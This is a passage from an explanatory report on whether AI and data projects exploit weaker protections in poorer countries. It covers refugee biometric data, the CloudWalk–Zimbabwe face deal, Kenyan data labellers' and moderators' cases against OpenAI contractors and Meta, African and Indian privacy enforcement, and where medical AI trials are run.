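Rich countries also take biometric data from people who cannot refuse. The EU has recorded the fingerprints of asylum seekers aged 14 and over since 2003, but it does not make them scan their eyes to buy groceries. Many German districts pay asylum seekers through an ordinary plastic card. It is fair to ask whether WFP could have tested its grocery eye scanners on people in Berlin. However, the scheme is a doubtful case of ethics dumping because it was an aid programme and WFP, unlike a company, has no home country whose rules it was escaping.

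Biometric records can be hard to undo. In northern Kenya, some citizens registered as refugees during droughts to get food, and gave their fingerprints. When they later applied for national identity cards, the government found them in the refugee database and turned them away. The Kenyan organisation Haki na Sheria estimated in *Biometric Purgatory* (2021) that about 40,000 people were affected. Without the card, they could not easily vote, open a bank account or get a formal job.

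### The Rohingya data

Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees, recording their fingerprints, iris scans and family details, and issued the cards they needed to get aid. In June 2021, Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* that Bangladesh had given Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who might return.

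Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. All but one said staff had told them to register for aid without mentioning sharing data with Myanmar. One man later noticed that his English-language receipt had a tick next to consent to share his data with Myanmar, though nobody had asked him. Only three of the 24 could read English. The organisation also spoke to 21 people on a list of those Myanmar had cleared to return. They learned that their data had been shared only when they heard they were on the list, and they all went into hiding in other camps for fear of being sent back.

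UNHCR denied wrongdoing, saying that staff had asked each family separately whether their data could go to Myanmar and had explained that they would get the card and aid whatever they answered. Both accounts may be partly right. Human Rights Watch's sample is small and was not chosen at random, so it cannot show how many of the 830,000 misunderstood. But the procedure UNHCR describes was weak even if staff followed it perfectly. In the same appointment that gave them access to food, exhausted people had to decide whether to share their data with the government they had fled, and many would have assumed that the two were linked. UNHCR could have issued the cards first and asked about Myanmar weeks later.

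No European government could lawfully have done this, because EU asylum law forbids officials to disclose information about an asylum application to the alleged persecutors. The registration was not an experiment, and the harm came from a transfer between governments. But the case shows what can happen to biometric data after people lose control of it, which is also the main worry about companies that collect it to train AI.

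### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe

In March 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed an agreement with CloudWalk Technology, a face recognition company in Guangzhou, China. Chinese state media reported that CloudWalk would supply systems for places such as airports and stations. It would also gain access to Zimbabwean faces to improve its software on darker skin. The company's chief executive, Yao Zhiqiang, said that technology built for Asian faces differed considerably from technology for Black ones. Amy Hawkins's 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, *Beijing's Big Brother Tech Needs African Faces*, brought the deal to wide attention, and writers on AI ethics have since cited the agreement as an example of data colonialism.

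Many accounts describe the exchange between Zimbabwe and CloudWalk as if it had happened, but there is evidence only of a plan. Neither party published the contract. No public record shows how many faces Zimbabwe handed over, if any, or that CloudWalk installed a national system or improved a product with Zimbabwean data. Zimbabwe did acquire face recognition equipment from another Chinese firm, Hikvision, and this is sometimes confused with the CloudWalk deal.

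The technical case for the deal was sound. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in *Gender Shades* (2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested programs that compare two faces. Many wrongly matched African and East Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, but several Chinese programs did well on East Asian faces. This suggests that training a program on more faces from a group makes it more accurate for that group. Police in the United States have arrested several Black people after false matches.

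Zimbabweans might not have benefited from greater accuracy, though, because the likely user was their own government. In August 2018, five months after the agreement, soldiers shot at people in Harare during protests over the election, and six died. A system that reliably identifies every protester may be even more dangerous than one that confuses them. In 2020 the United States restricted exports to CloudWalk over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. Nobody appears to have asked for consent from the Zimbabweans whose photographs were in government files, and the country had no general data protection law until December 2021.

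Even if the transfer had taken place, it would not clearly have been ethics dumping, because CloudWalk would have been treating Zimbabweans much as it treated people at home. China had no comprehensive privacy law in 2018 either, and Chinese companies trained face recognition on Chinese citizens' faces with little consent. The better objection is that the Zimbabwean state was trading data that belonged to its citizens for a product that could be used against them.

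Developers can improve the accuracy of face recognition using images of people who have given informed consent, though this has not always happened in rich countries either. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors for Google had offered homeless Black people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for face scans, and had sometimes told them it was a game. Google suspended the programme. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a set of videos of 3,011 paid participants who had agreed to appear, so that developers could check their software across skin tones. A later version added people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam and the Philippines. The dataset is far smaller than a national photograph database, and developers mainly use it to test software, not to train it.

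## What risks do people who label data and review harmful content carry?

Developers pay people to review and label text, pictures and videos, some of which are horrifying. The best evidence of how this work affects people comes from Nairobi, where former Facebook moderators have been suing Facebook's owner, Meta, since 2022.

### How the work reaches the worker

OpenAI and Meta employ few of these workers directly. They contract outsourcing firms to hire the staff, run the offices and check speed and accuracy. One of the best known is Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya and Uganda. Other work goes through online platforms that hand out small tasks, as SOMO's *Kenya* describes. Workers often do not know who the client is. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Kenyans on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged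 to Scale AI, an American company that supplies data to big technology firms. In March 2024 Remotasks stopped offering work in Kenya and Nigeria without explanation, according to *DATA4MODS*, a project that maps the industry.

To build a safety filter, a developer sends workers thousands of passages of text to read and label for content such as hate speech or sexual violence. The developer then uses the labeled passages to train a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for a category such as violence. If a passage labeled violent scores 0.2, training adjusts the program slightly to raise that score, and it repeats this process across all the passages many times. The finished program can score text that no worker has read. The developer might block any chatbot answer that scores above 0.8, and can use the same scores to remove violent text from the next model's training data.

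Content moderators do a similar job on live posts. They decide whether a post breaks the platform's rules, and the company can train its detection software on those decisions. Other data workers choose the better of two chatbot answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the chosen one.

Nobody knows how many people do this work. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) cites an estimate of 100,000 outsourced moderators worldwide. The African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data-rights non-profit, have mapped the African part of the industry. Their research, first published in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Kypraiou, Kgomo and colleagues, 2025), covers 17 firms and 43 of Africa's 55 countries and includes a questionnaire of 81 workers. One map follows data from 39 countries to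 outsourcing firms, mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and on to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, according to *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). The maps show how widely firms recruit, but not how many people they employ. Because a union helped run the project, the 81 workers may have more complaints than most workers.

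### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the work using internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers. About three dozen people read passages of around 100 to well over 1,000 words, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail. One man had recurring visions of a scene he had read, and all four said the work had scarred them.

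The workers and the two companies disagree about the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no targets |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Left pay to Sama |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could get only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time | Understood that Sama offered individual counselling and let workers refuse tasks |

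Workers had between two and four minutes per passage by their own figures, and almost eight by Sama's. Most of the team were in the lowest grade, and Sama would not say which jobs paid the most. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered offices, benefits and supervisors. Even so, OpenAI could have doubled a junior labeller's take-home pay by paying Sama just over 10% more.

Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, saying OpenAI had asked it to collect images in some illegal categories. Sama had already delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Workers said managers told them the reason was an exposé in *TIME* that month about Sama's work for Facebook. Most labellers moved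 to lower-paid work without their bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One said they had told managers the work was how they provided for their families.

### The moderators' cases against Meta

Sama also ran Facebook's moderation centre for sub-Saharan Africa. Moderators there at first had 70 seconds to judge each item, and later 50, according to court papers described in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026). Some had to watch violence from their own countries. A former university teacher whom Hellerstein calls Wabe saw his friends' faces in the content within weeks of starting. Another moderator told the court that nobody had warned him at his interview what he would see, and that on his first day he watched footage of Boko Haram militants murdering five men, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma,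 exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026).

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. When the moderation centre closed in early 2023, about 185 moderators brought a second case. They said that Sama had dismissed them for organising a union and that Majorel, the next contractor, had blacklisted them. According to AP, they want $1.6 billion.

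The moderators' main medical evidence comes from Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He diagnosed more than 140 of them with conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. Of those he assessed, 81% had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Kanyanya concluded that their work was the main cause.

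This evidence is limited because the patients were suing, nobody had assessed them before they took the job, and there was no comparison group. Some came from countries at war and may have had other traumas. However, even if every claimant he did not assess was well, about 60% of the whole group would still have severe PTSD. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual also includes PTSD caused by images people have to view for work. There is strong evidence that many moderators were seriously ill, but weaker evidence of how much of the illness the job caused. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

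Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland and did not employ the moderators. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri kept Meta in Motaung's case. Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that he accepted that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue there. That June, in the second case, Justice Byram Ongaya called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked on Facebook's own software. He ordered that their pay continue and that Meta provide psychiatric care. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the moderators, welcomed this as probably a world first, but the order was interim and does not settle the case.

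Mediation failed that autumn. In December 2023 a judge found that Meta had not paid the moderators' wages as ordered, but that the failure was not deliberate enough to be contempt of court, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead.

The moderators have also used European data protection law, which gives people a right to see records about themselves, to look for evidence of Meta's role. Kauna Malgwi, a former moderator, could use it because Sama has an office in the Netherlands. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama sent her some payslips and part of her confidentiality agreement but did not disclose that it had shared her data with Meta. She learned this from Meta's reply. The data sharing suggests that Meta was more than a distant customer, though it does not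 make Meta her employer. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) examine how other data workers can use the same rights.

In April 2026 the labour court refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and ordered a Meta executive and several of Sama's witnesses to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute the executive's statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. By November 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether the companies had wronged the moderators. That month the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

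Another 30 workers have sued Meta and Sama over a newer job. They say they had to label sexual and violent videos, including footage from Meta's smart glasses, and sign agreements not to talk about it. In 2023, Sama announced that it would stop content moderation to focus on labelling images and video for computer vision. If the new claims are true, its staff still had to view disturbing material after that change.

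### Moderators in the United States and Europe

Moderation also harms people in rich countries. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 American moderators, who had worked for contractors, to settle a case that had begun less than two years earlier. It did not admit wrongdoing. Each moderator was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more. Facebook also agreed to provide weekly sessions with a licensed counsellor for moderators who saw graphic content every day, and to let moderators mute videos and view them in black and white.

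In January 2024 a Barcelona court treated a moderator's mental illness as a workplace injury. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus lost its contract with Meta and laid off 2,062 people in the city, under a package agreed with the main unions. A smaller union is suing to cancel the layoffs. It alleges retaliation, since more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay differences based on language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). European moderators also have serious grievances, but they get more help from courts and unions.

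Pay differs even more. Moderators in Kenya earned about $2.20 an hour, according to court papers in the case there, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators elsewhere. Prices in Kenya are roughly a third of American prices, so $2.20 buys about as much there as $6 or $7 would in the United States. Even after adjusting for prices, the Kenyan wage is worth less than half as much.

### The wage and the hazard

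Defenders of this work usually argue that it pays better than the alternatives. Sama presents itself as an "impact sourcing" company that hires people from poor communities and gives them living wages, medical cover and mental health support, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). About 35,000 Kenyans work in outsourcing of all kinds, and a consultancy quoted in The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) thinks there could be 100,000 within a few years. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that assesses employers, notes that the government is counting on these jobs to reduce youth unemployment. The 1,108 people who lost their jobs at Sama in 2026 could fairly say that losing the work also hurt them.

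It is less clear that the pay was good. Junior labellers on the OpenAI project took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, including their bonus for explicit content, when the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The labellers' figure is after tax, which exaggerates the difference. They earned about the same as a receptionist on the minimum wage, but had to read far worse material. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) did fieldwork at three of Sama's East African centres for *The poverty of ethical AI* and found low wages, insecure work and tight discipline.

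Critics also reply that the client outsources the psychological risk along with the work. A company can pay less in Nairobi because rent and food cost less there, but a video of a murder is just as disturbing. A moderator with PTSD may need years of treatment, and the moderators say their medical cover was around 50,000 shillings (about $390). Once that money runs out, their families and public hospitals bear the cost.

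Workers can reasonably accept a dangerous job for extra pay if they know the danger. Some data labellers and content reviewers say they did not know it, and confidentiality agreements make it harder for them to warn new recruits. A deal that hides its main danger is easier to criticise than one that discloses it, though whether a deal can be unfair when it leaves someone better off is a wider question.

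Ending the work would not solve the problem. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that a separate Kenyan case returned to the High Court in November 2026. In that case, victims of hate speech during Ethiopia's civil war accuse Facebook of spreading it. One of their demands is that Facebook employ enough moderators who know the local languages. It would be better to keep the jobs, limit each person's exposure, and pay for treatment that continues after they leave.

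### Are data workers research participants?

An ethics committee would have asked what the workers would see, for how long, and who would treat them. In the United States, its authority to ask depends on whether the workers are "human subjects". The federal rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that the answer in most cases depends on whether the information is "about" the workers.

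Some crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, clearly qualify as research subjects because the researchers are studying the workers themselves. In one study, two groups of workers wrote questions about the same passages, and one group earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the questions to see how the two methods affected what people wrote. In another study, workers each wrote seven truths and seven lies, and the researchers looked at how lying varied with age and gender.

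Someone who marks the nouns in a sentence gives the researcher information about the sentence rather than about themselves. Researchers often do this kind of labelling, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a task does not become an experiment because someone else does it, so the worker is best seen as an addition to the research team. Interacting with a person and using what they produce is not enough to make them a human subject, since every laboratory assistant would then be one.

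By this reasoning Sama's labellers were not human subjects, because OpenAI wanted to learn about the passages, not the labellers. This seems the right reading of the rule, but its results are odd because it depends on what the researcher learns and ignores what the person goes through. A university volunteer who fills in a harmless questionnaire about her mood gets at least a committee's confirmation that the study is exempt from full review, while someone who reads about child abuse all day gets no review at all.

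Committees disagree about the rule. Some US colleges exclude interviews about things or policies, while others include almost any published study that involves interacting with people. Boaz Shmueli and colleagues argue that all such crowdworkers should be treated as human subjects. They found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 mentioned ethics review or an exemption.

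Splitting a project can also avoid review here, as it did with Facebook's mood experiment. One team can collect labels, replace the workers' names with numbers and publish the data. A second team can then use the data to study the workers, for example by training a program to recognise which of them wrote a text. Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the rule's list of verbs, so that a team would need approval to publish such data. They also want committees to consider a series of related studies together.

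They argue that labour law is the right protection for workers who are not human subjects. It can give them back pay, compensation and the right to bargain, which an ethics committee cannot. In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). Calling data workers human subjects would also have changed little in Nairobi, because the federal rule does not bind companies that use their own money.

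However, labour law often helps only after someone is ill, and it mainly binds the employer, while the client decides what workers look at. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, claims in *Human Capital* (2026) that a 2024 law lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm. If she is right, future moderators may not be able to bring a case like Motaung's. An outside review by an ethics committee or labour inspector before the work starts would still be useful.

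The OpenAI contracts come closer to ethics dumping than Facebook's moderation does, because the labels were for developing a new system. A research project can treat its staff unethically even if they are not its subjects, for example by giving lab assistants toxic solvents without gloves. But OpenAI could lawfully have hired Americans to read the same passages at a higher wage. Meta's double standard is clearer. In 2020 it agreed to specific safeguards for its American moderators, and if the Kenyan moderators' account is right, it did not ensure equivalent protection for people doing the same job in Nairobi. That is a serious charge about working conditions, but moderating Facebook is not research, so this is not ethics dumping in the narrow sense.

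## Are protections weaker in the host countries, and do developers choose them for that reason?

Former moderators in Nairobi have spent more than four years suing Meta, but they have been able to do so in Kenyan courts under Kenyan law. Critics of ethics dumping often assume that host countries offer little protection and that developers go there for that reason. These two claims need separate evidence, because a country with weak rules can attract no developers, or can attract them because patients there lack doctors.

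### Privacy laws on paper

Most countries now have a general law on personal data. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) covers the period from Sweden's 1973 law to March 2025 and finds that more than five countries a year have passed such a law since 2020. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* gives a newer total of 179 out of 240 jurisdictions, including territories as well as countries. Africa has caught up quickly. In 2020, only half of its countries had such a law, compared with 96% in Europe, according to UN figures reported by the news site Scoop.

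Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey report in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* that the United States is the most populous country without a comprehensive national privacy law. It has state laws and laws for particular sectors, such as health care. An American company that collects images of faces in Nairobi is therefore subject to a broader privacy law there than any federal law at home. Kenya is also working towards a mutual "adequacy" arrangement with the European Union, in which each side accepts the other's protection as good enough for data to flow freely. Msafiri reports in *Kassait wins global privacy award* that Kenya would be the first African country to get one.

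Kenya, Nigeria and India have all passed general laws since 2019, but the laws differ a good deal.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Data Protection Act, 2023 | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 |
| Largest fine | KSh 5 million (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is higher | ₹2.5 billion (about $27 million) |
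| Research | Exempt if the results identify nobody and the researcher meets certain conditions | Reuse of data allowed with safeguards | Exempt if nobody uses the data to make decisions about the individual and the researcher meets government standards |

Because Kenya's law limits penalties to "whichever is lower," a company with $4 billion in revenue faces the same maximum there as a company with $4 million. In Nigeria the larger company could owe $80 million.

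India's research exemption is probably the most useful to an AI developer. A company that trains a diagnostic model on hospital scans makes no decisions about the patients in those scans, so it could argue that the exemption covers it. The Act does not define research, so it is unclear whether commercial training counts. The Act also does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer can probably train face recognition on photographs that Indians post publicly.

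### What the regulators can enforce

Kenya's data protection office began with KSh 11 million after asking for 50 million, according to The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget*. In the year to June 2025, it had KSh 860 million (about $6.7 million). The Kenyan Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* says two employees made up about 2% of the workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 100. The UK Information Commissioner's Office has about ten times as many staff for a population only about a fifth larger.

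The Kenyan office received 2,071 complaints that year and resolved 1,988 of them, which is a lot for its size. But it collected only KSh 754,454 in fines (about $5,800), less than a thousandth of its budget. The annual report gives the number of penalty notices as seven in one place and 20 in another. Seven is more likely to be that year's figure, because allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports 20 as the total since the Act took effect.

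Kenya's data protection office orders compensation more often than it issues fines. It had made 184 such orders by January 2026, and those from 2025 came to more than KSh 30 million (about $230,000), according to Olage (2026), in *Ferdinand Omanyala Among Those Awarded Millions Over Privacy Breaches*. These awards help someone whose photograph a hotel used without asking, but they would not worry a large foreign developer. The office can fine a company at most KSh 5 million, the amount of its first penalty, against the phone maker Oppo in 2022. By comparison, Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion for using residents' faces without permission.

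Immaculate Kassait, who led Kenya's data protection office for its first six years, told Capital FM in November 2026 that talks with foreign technology companies were "always lopsided" because Kenya relies on other countries' infrastructure. She also doubted that companies tell people when their data is reused to train AI. The office is KSh 3.7 billion short of the KSh 12.64 billion it needs for its 2025 to 2029 plan, as Gichana (2025) reports in *Kenya's Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC's 2025–2029 Strategy*.

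Nigeria has been much more willing to impose large penalties. Its consumer watchdog fined Meta $220 million in 2024, and its data regulator fined the company $32.8 million in February 2025 over advertising that relied on tracking users. Collecting the money is harder. Meta lost its first appeal against the larger fine, but in September 2026 it was negotiating a settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). It settled the smaller case in 2025, and the following June the data regulator launched a two-year privacy programme with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The programme may do some good, but a regulator that runs its training with a company's help will find it awkward to investigate that company again.

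Nigerian courts also enforce privacy law. In September 2026 a Lagos judge held that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to justify profiling them for advertisements, and ordered it to pay $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). But Nigeria has too few data protection officers to make the law work inside organisations. Its regulator says that the country needs 480,000 more, and that it has certified just over 10,000, according to allAfrica.

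India's government issued the detailed rules for its data protection law only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply with most duties. It gave the new enforcement board four seats, for a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

Host countries' rules on AI are less developed than their rules on data. *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* (Junck, 2026) cites the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which found that 30 of the 40 African countries it assessed lacked robust safeguards. The paper adds that many rights-based rules cannot be enforced and that courts often lack money or independence. Protection is therefore usually weaker in practice than the number of privacy laws suggests. But Kenya's High Court made Worldcoin delete its data, and the United States has no general privacy law that would have let a federal court order the same.

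### Can ethics committees judge AI?

Data regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, while an ethics committee can stop a study before it starts. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Global Forum on Bioethics in Research's November 2022 meeting in Cape Town and reviews earlier findings about these committees. Members of South African committees varied in how well they understood the rules on sharing health data. American committees were also poorly prepared to review AI researchers' plans for managing and sharing data.

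Under US rules, ethics committees also should not count the long-term effects of applying a study's findings as a risk of the research. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on old records, and the model may underdiagnose a minority. The harm would fall on future patients, few of whom are in the records, so an American committee may conclude that it has no power to object. A committee in a host country without such a rule can ask about that harm.

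Unlike a drug, an AI tool can also change after a committee approves its trial. A developer can replace the language model behind a clinical tool overnight, so the committee has to decide in advance which changes need its permission again.

Shaw and colleagues suggest that committees consult outside experts, because it would make little sense for every committee to recruit an AI specialist. They also point to a Kenyan rule that internationally funded projects must have a local lead investigator, who is accountable for how the data are used. However, the local lead may depend on the foreign partner for their salary.

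Guidance has improved since the Cape Town meeting. In March 2023 the Indian Council of Medical Research published guidelines on AI in health research, under which committees should consider where the data came from, whether its selection is biased, and how the researchers will compensate people who are harmed. Kenya's data office published a note on research data in the year to June 2025 and has since issued guidance on AI. WHO's 2026 document on AI research, which includes worked cases and lists of questions, is the most practical help for a committee that has never reviewed such a study.

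These documents do not show how well committees apply them. Guinea-Bissau's committee approved the hepatitis B trial although its members had reportedly never met, while the Nairobi committee gave a full review to a study that its sponsors called quality improvement. Shaw and colleagues describe ethics dumping as taking a contentious study to a committee in a poorer country in the hope of easier approval. Testing whether that works would require sending the same AI protocol to committees in several countries and comparing their decisions.

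### The evidence on motive

Shaw and colleagues consider the risk of ethics dumping in health AI high, but acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented it. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that strict EU rules push developers abroad, and describe three obstacles to getting health data in Europe. Hospitals keep records in incompatible formats, the organisations that hold large data sets charge high prices or refuse to share, and the law limits how health data can be used.

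Only the legal obstacle involves weaker protection elsewhere. A developer frustrated by data formats and prices would look abroad even if Europe had no privacy law. It might not find much there. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Alami, Rivard and colleagues, 2020) reports that good health data are also scarce or hard to collect in LMICs. The EU also requires the training data for high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI, to represent the people the product is for. Records from Lagos are therefore of limited use for a tool to be sold in Lyon.

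No direct evidence of motive, such as a memo on choosing a site or testimony from someone involved in the decision, has emerged from the main AI cases. Cambridge Analytica's emails show that it was looking for customers. Letters between the company behind Worldcoin and the Kenyan regulator show that the company was prepared to ignore an instruction, but not why it had gone to Kenya.

The best-documented example of a developer moving to escape the rules on AI comes from the United States. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. The next day Uber sent the cars by lorry to Arizona, where the governor had criticised California's regulation and invited the company in. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe.

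Uber's motive is clear because a regulator stopped its test and the company immediately moved to a place with looser rules. Sergio Canavero similarly moved to China after his university rejected his head transplant plan. The lack of a recorded refusal doesn't show that AI companies in Africa or Asia have purer motives than Uber's, since they may never have asked a regulator at home for permission.

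### Where trials of medical AI take place

If weak rules strongly attracted tests, poor countries would host many of them. In a 2024 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ryan Han and colleagues found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice published between 2018 and November 2023. The United States and China hosted far more than any other country. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but hosted a handful of the trials at most, compared with the 16 or so it would have hosted in proportion to its population.

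Counting trials by country income would make LMICs look well represented, because the World Bank classed China as an upper-middle-income country throughout that period. Most of the LMIC trials would involve Chinese hospitals testing Chinese software on Chinese patients, with no testing moved abroad. A useful count would separate China from the other LMICs, and trials with a foreign sponsor from local ones.

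The shortage of African trials suggests neglect more than dumping, and neglect can also harm patients. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite research in which the same breast cancer detection technology was less effective in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. A hospital that buys a tool without a local trial may not discover such a problem until the tool has missed diagnoses. Alami and colleagues fear that weak governance will let companies sell products in LMICs that could not get approval in rich countries, on the theory that something is better than nothing. Patients would then be using unproven products without anyone recording the results.

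That possibility also limits what the trial counts can prove. Researchers who run and publish a randomised trial have usually gone through ethics review. Facebook's experiment with its news feed and Salta's pregnancy predictions would not appear in any registry of medical trials. The organisers of the Cape Town forum received far fewer accounts of AI in use than they had expected, perhaps because there was little use in 2022 or because companies saw no reason to write about it. The evidence shows that careful trials are rare in poor countries, but not how common careless tests are.

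### Other reasons to test in a poorer country

Africa has about a quarter of the world's disease burden and 3% of its health workers, according to Alami and colleagues. Software that helps a nurse do part of a specialist's job is more useful where there is no specialist. In a trial in Rwanda, Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues (2022) used AI to read photographs of diabetic patients' retinas. About 52% of the patients who got their result immediately went to an eye doctor, compared with about 40% of those who had to wait for a human grader. A trial in a city with many eye doctors would not have tested whether the software helps where they are scarce.

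Some diseases are also easier to study where they are common. Nigeria has the highest reported rate of peripartum cardiomyopathy, a form of heart failure that develops around childbirth. Demilade Adedinsewo of the Mayo Clinic in the United States and her colleagues randomised 1,232 women at six Nigerian hospitals to usual care or to AI screening that included a digital stethoscope. They reported in 2024 that the stethoscope detected weak hearts in 4.1% of the screened women, compared with 2.0% of the women given usual care. The high rate of the disease in Nigeria gave the American sponsor an obvious medical reason to run the trial there.

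Lower costs may also draw developers to these countries, but some of the savings depend on weaker protections. Staff and premises are cheaper in Nairobi than in Boston, and busy clinics recruit quickly. Penda's trial enrolled all its patients in about three months. Saving on rent wrongs nobody, but other savings come from doing less for participants, for instance by not insuring them against injury or by ending follow-up early. A sponsor that saves on treatment for people its product has harmed is taking advantage of weaker protections, even if it gives cost as its reason.

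Some developers are simply working in their own country, like the Kenyan team that built a newborn-care tool. Charles Onu, who grew up in Nigeria, founded Ubenwa to detect breathing problems from babies' cries, and the company has recorded newborns in Nigeria, Brazil and Canada. Tools from middle-income countries are also tested in wealthy ones. The health service in Glasgow, for example, has tested chest X-ray software from Qure.ai, a company based in Mumbai.

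Some governments invite the tests. Rwanda has for years advertised itself as a place to try out new technology before taking it elsewhere. In 2016 the American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone, years before it had permission for routine commercial deliveries in the United States. Rwanda then wrote drone rules that give operators more freedom if they can show that a flight is safe. A 2022 study by Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues found that hospitals using the drones threw away 67% less expired blood. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation chose Rwanda as the first country for Horizon 1000, their programme for AI in clinics.

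Rwanda's rules attracted Zipline, so regulation can influence where companies test. But the government changed the rules on purpose, and its own hospitals received the blood Zipline delivered. It is less clear whether Rwandans could have objected. A government that tolerates little opposition can agree to a pilot much faster than one that has to win over a sceptical parliament and press, and companies may value that speed more than any particular gap in the law.

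### Utah's prescribing pilot

Rich places also relax their rules to attract ambitious tests. A 2024 Utah law lets officials suspend some rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. In a pilot that began there on 5 October 2026, AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The company calls the pilot the first of its kind in the United States. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

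Oversight of the Nolla pilot loosens in stages:

- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription;
- up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards;
- after that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

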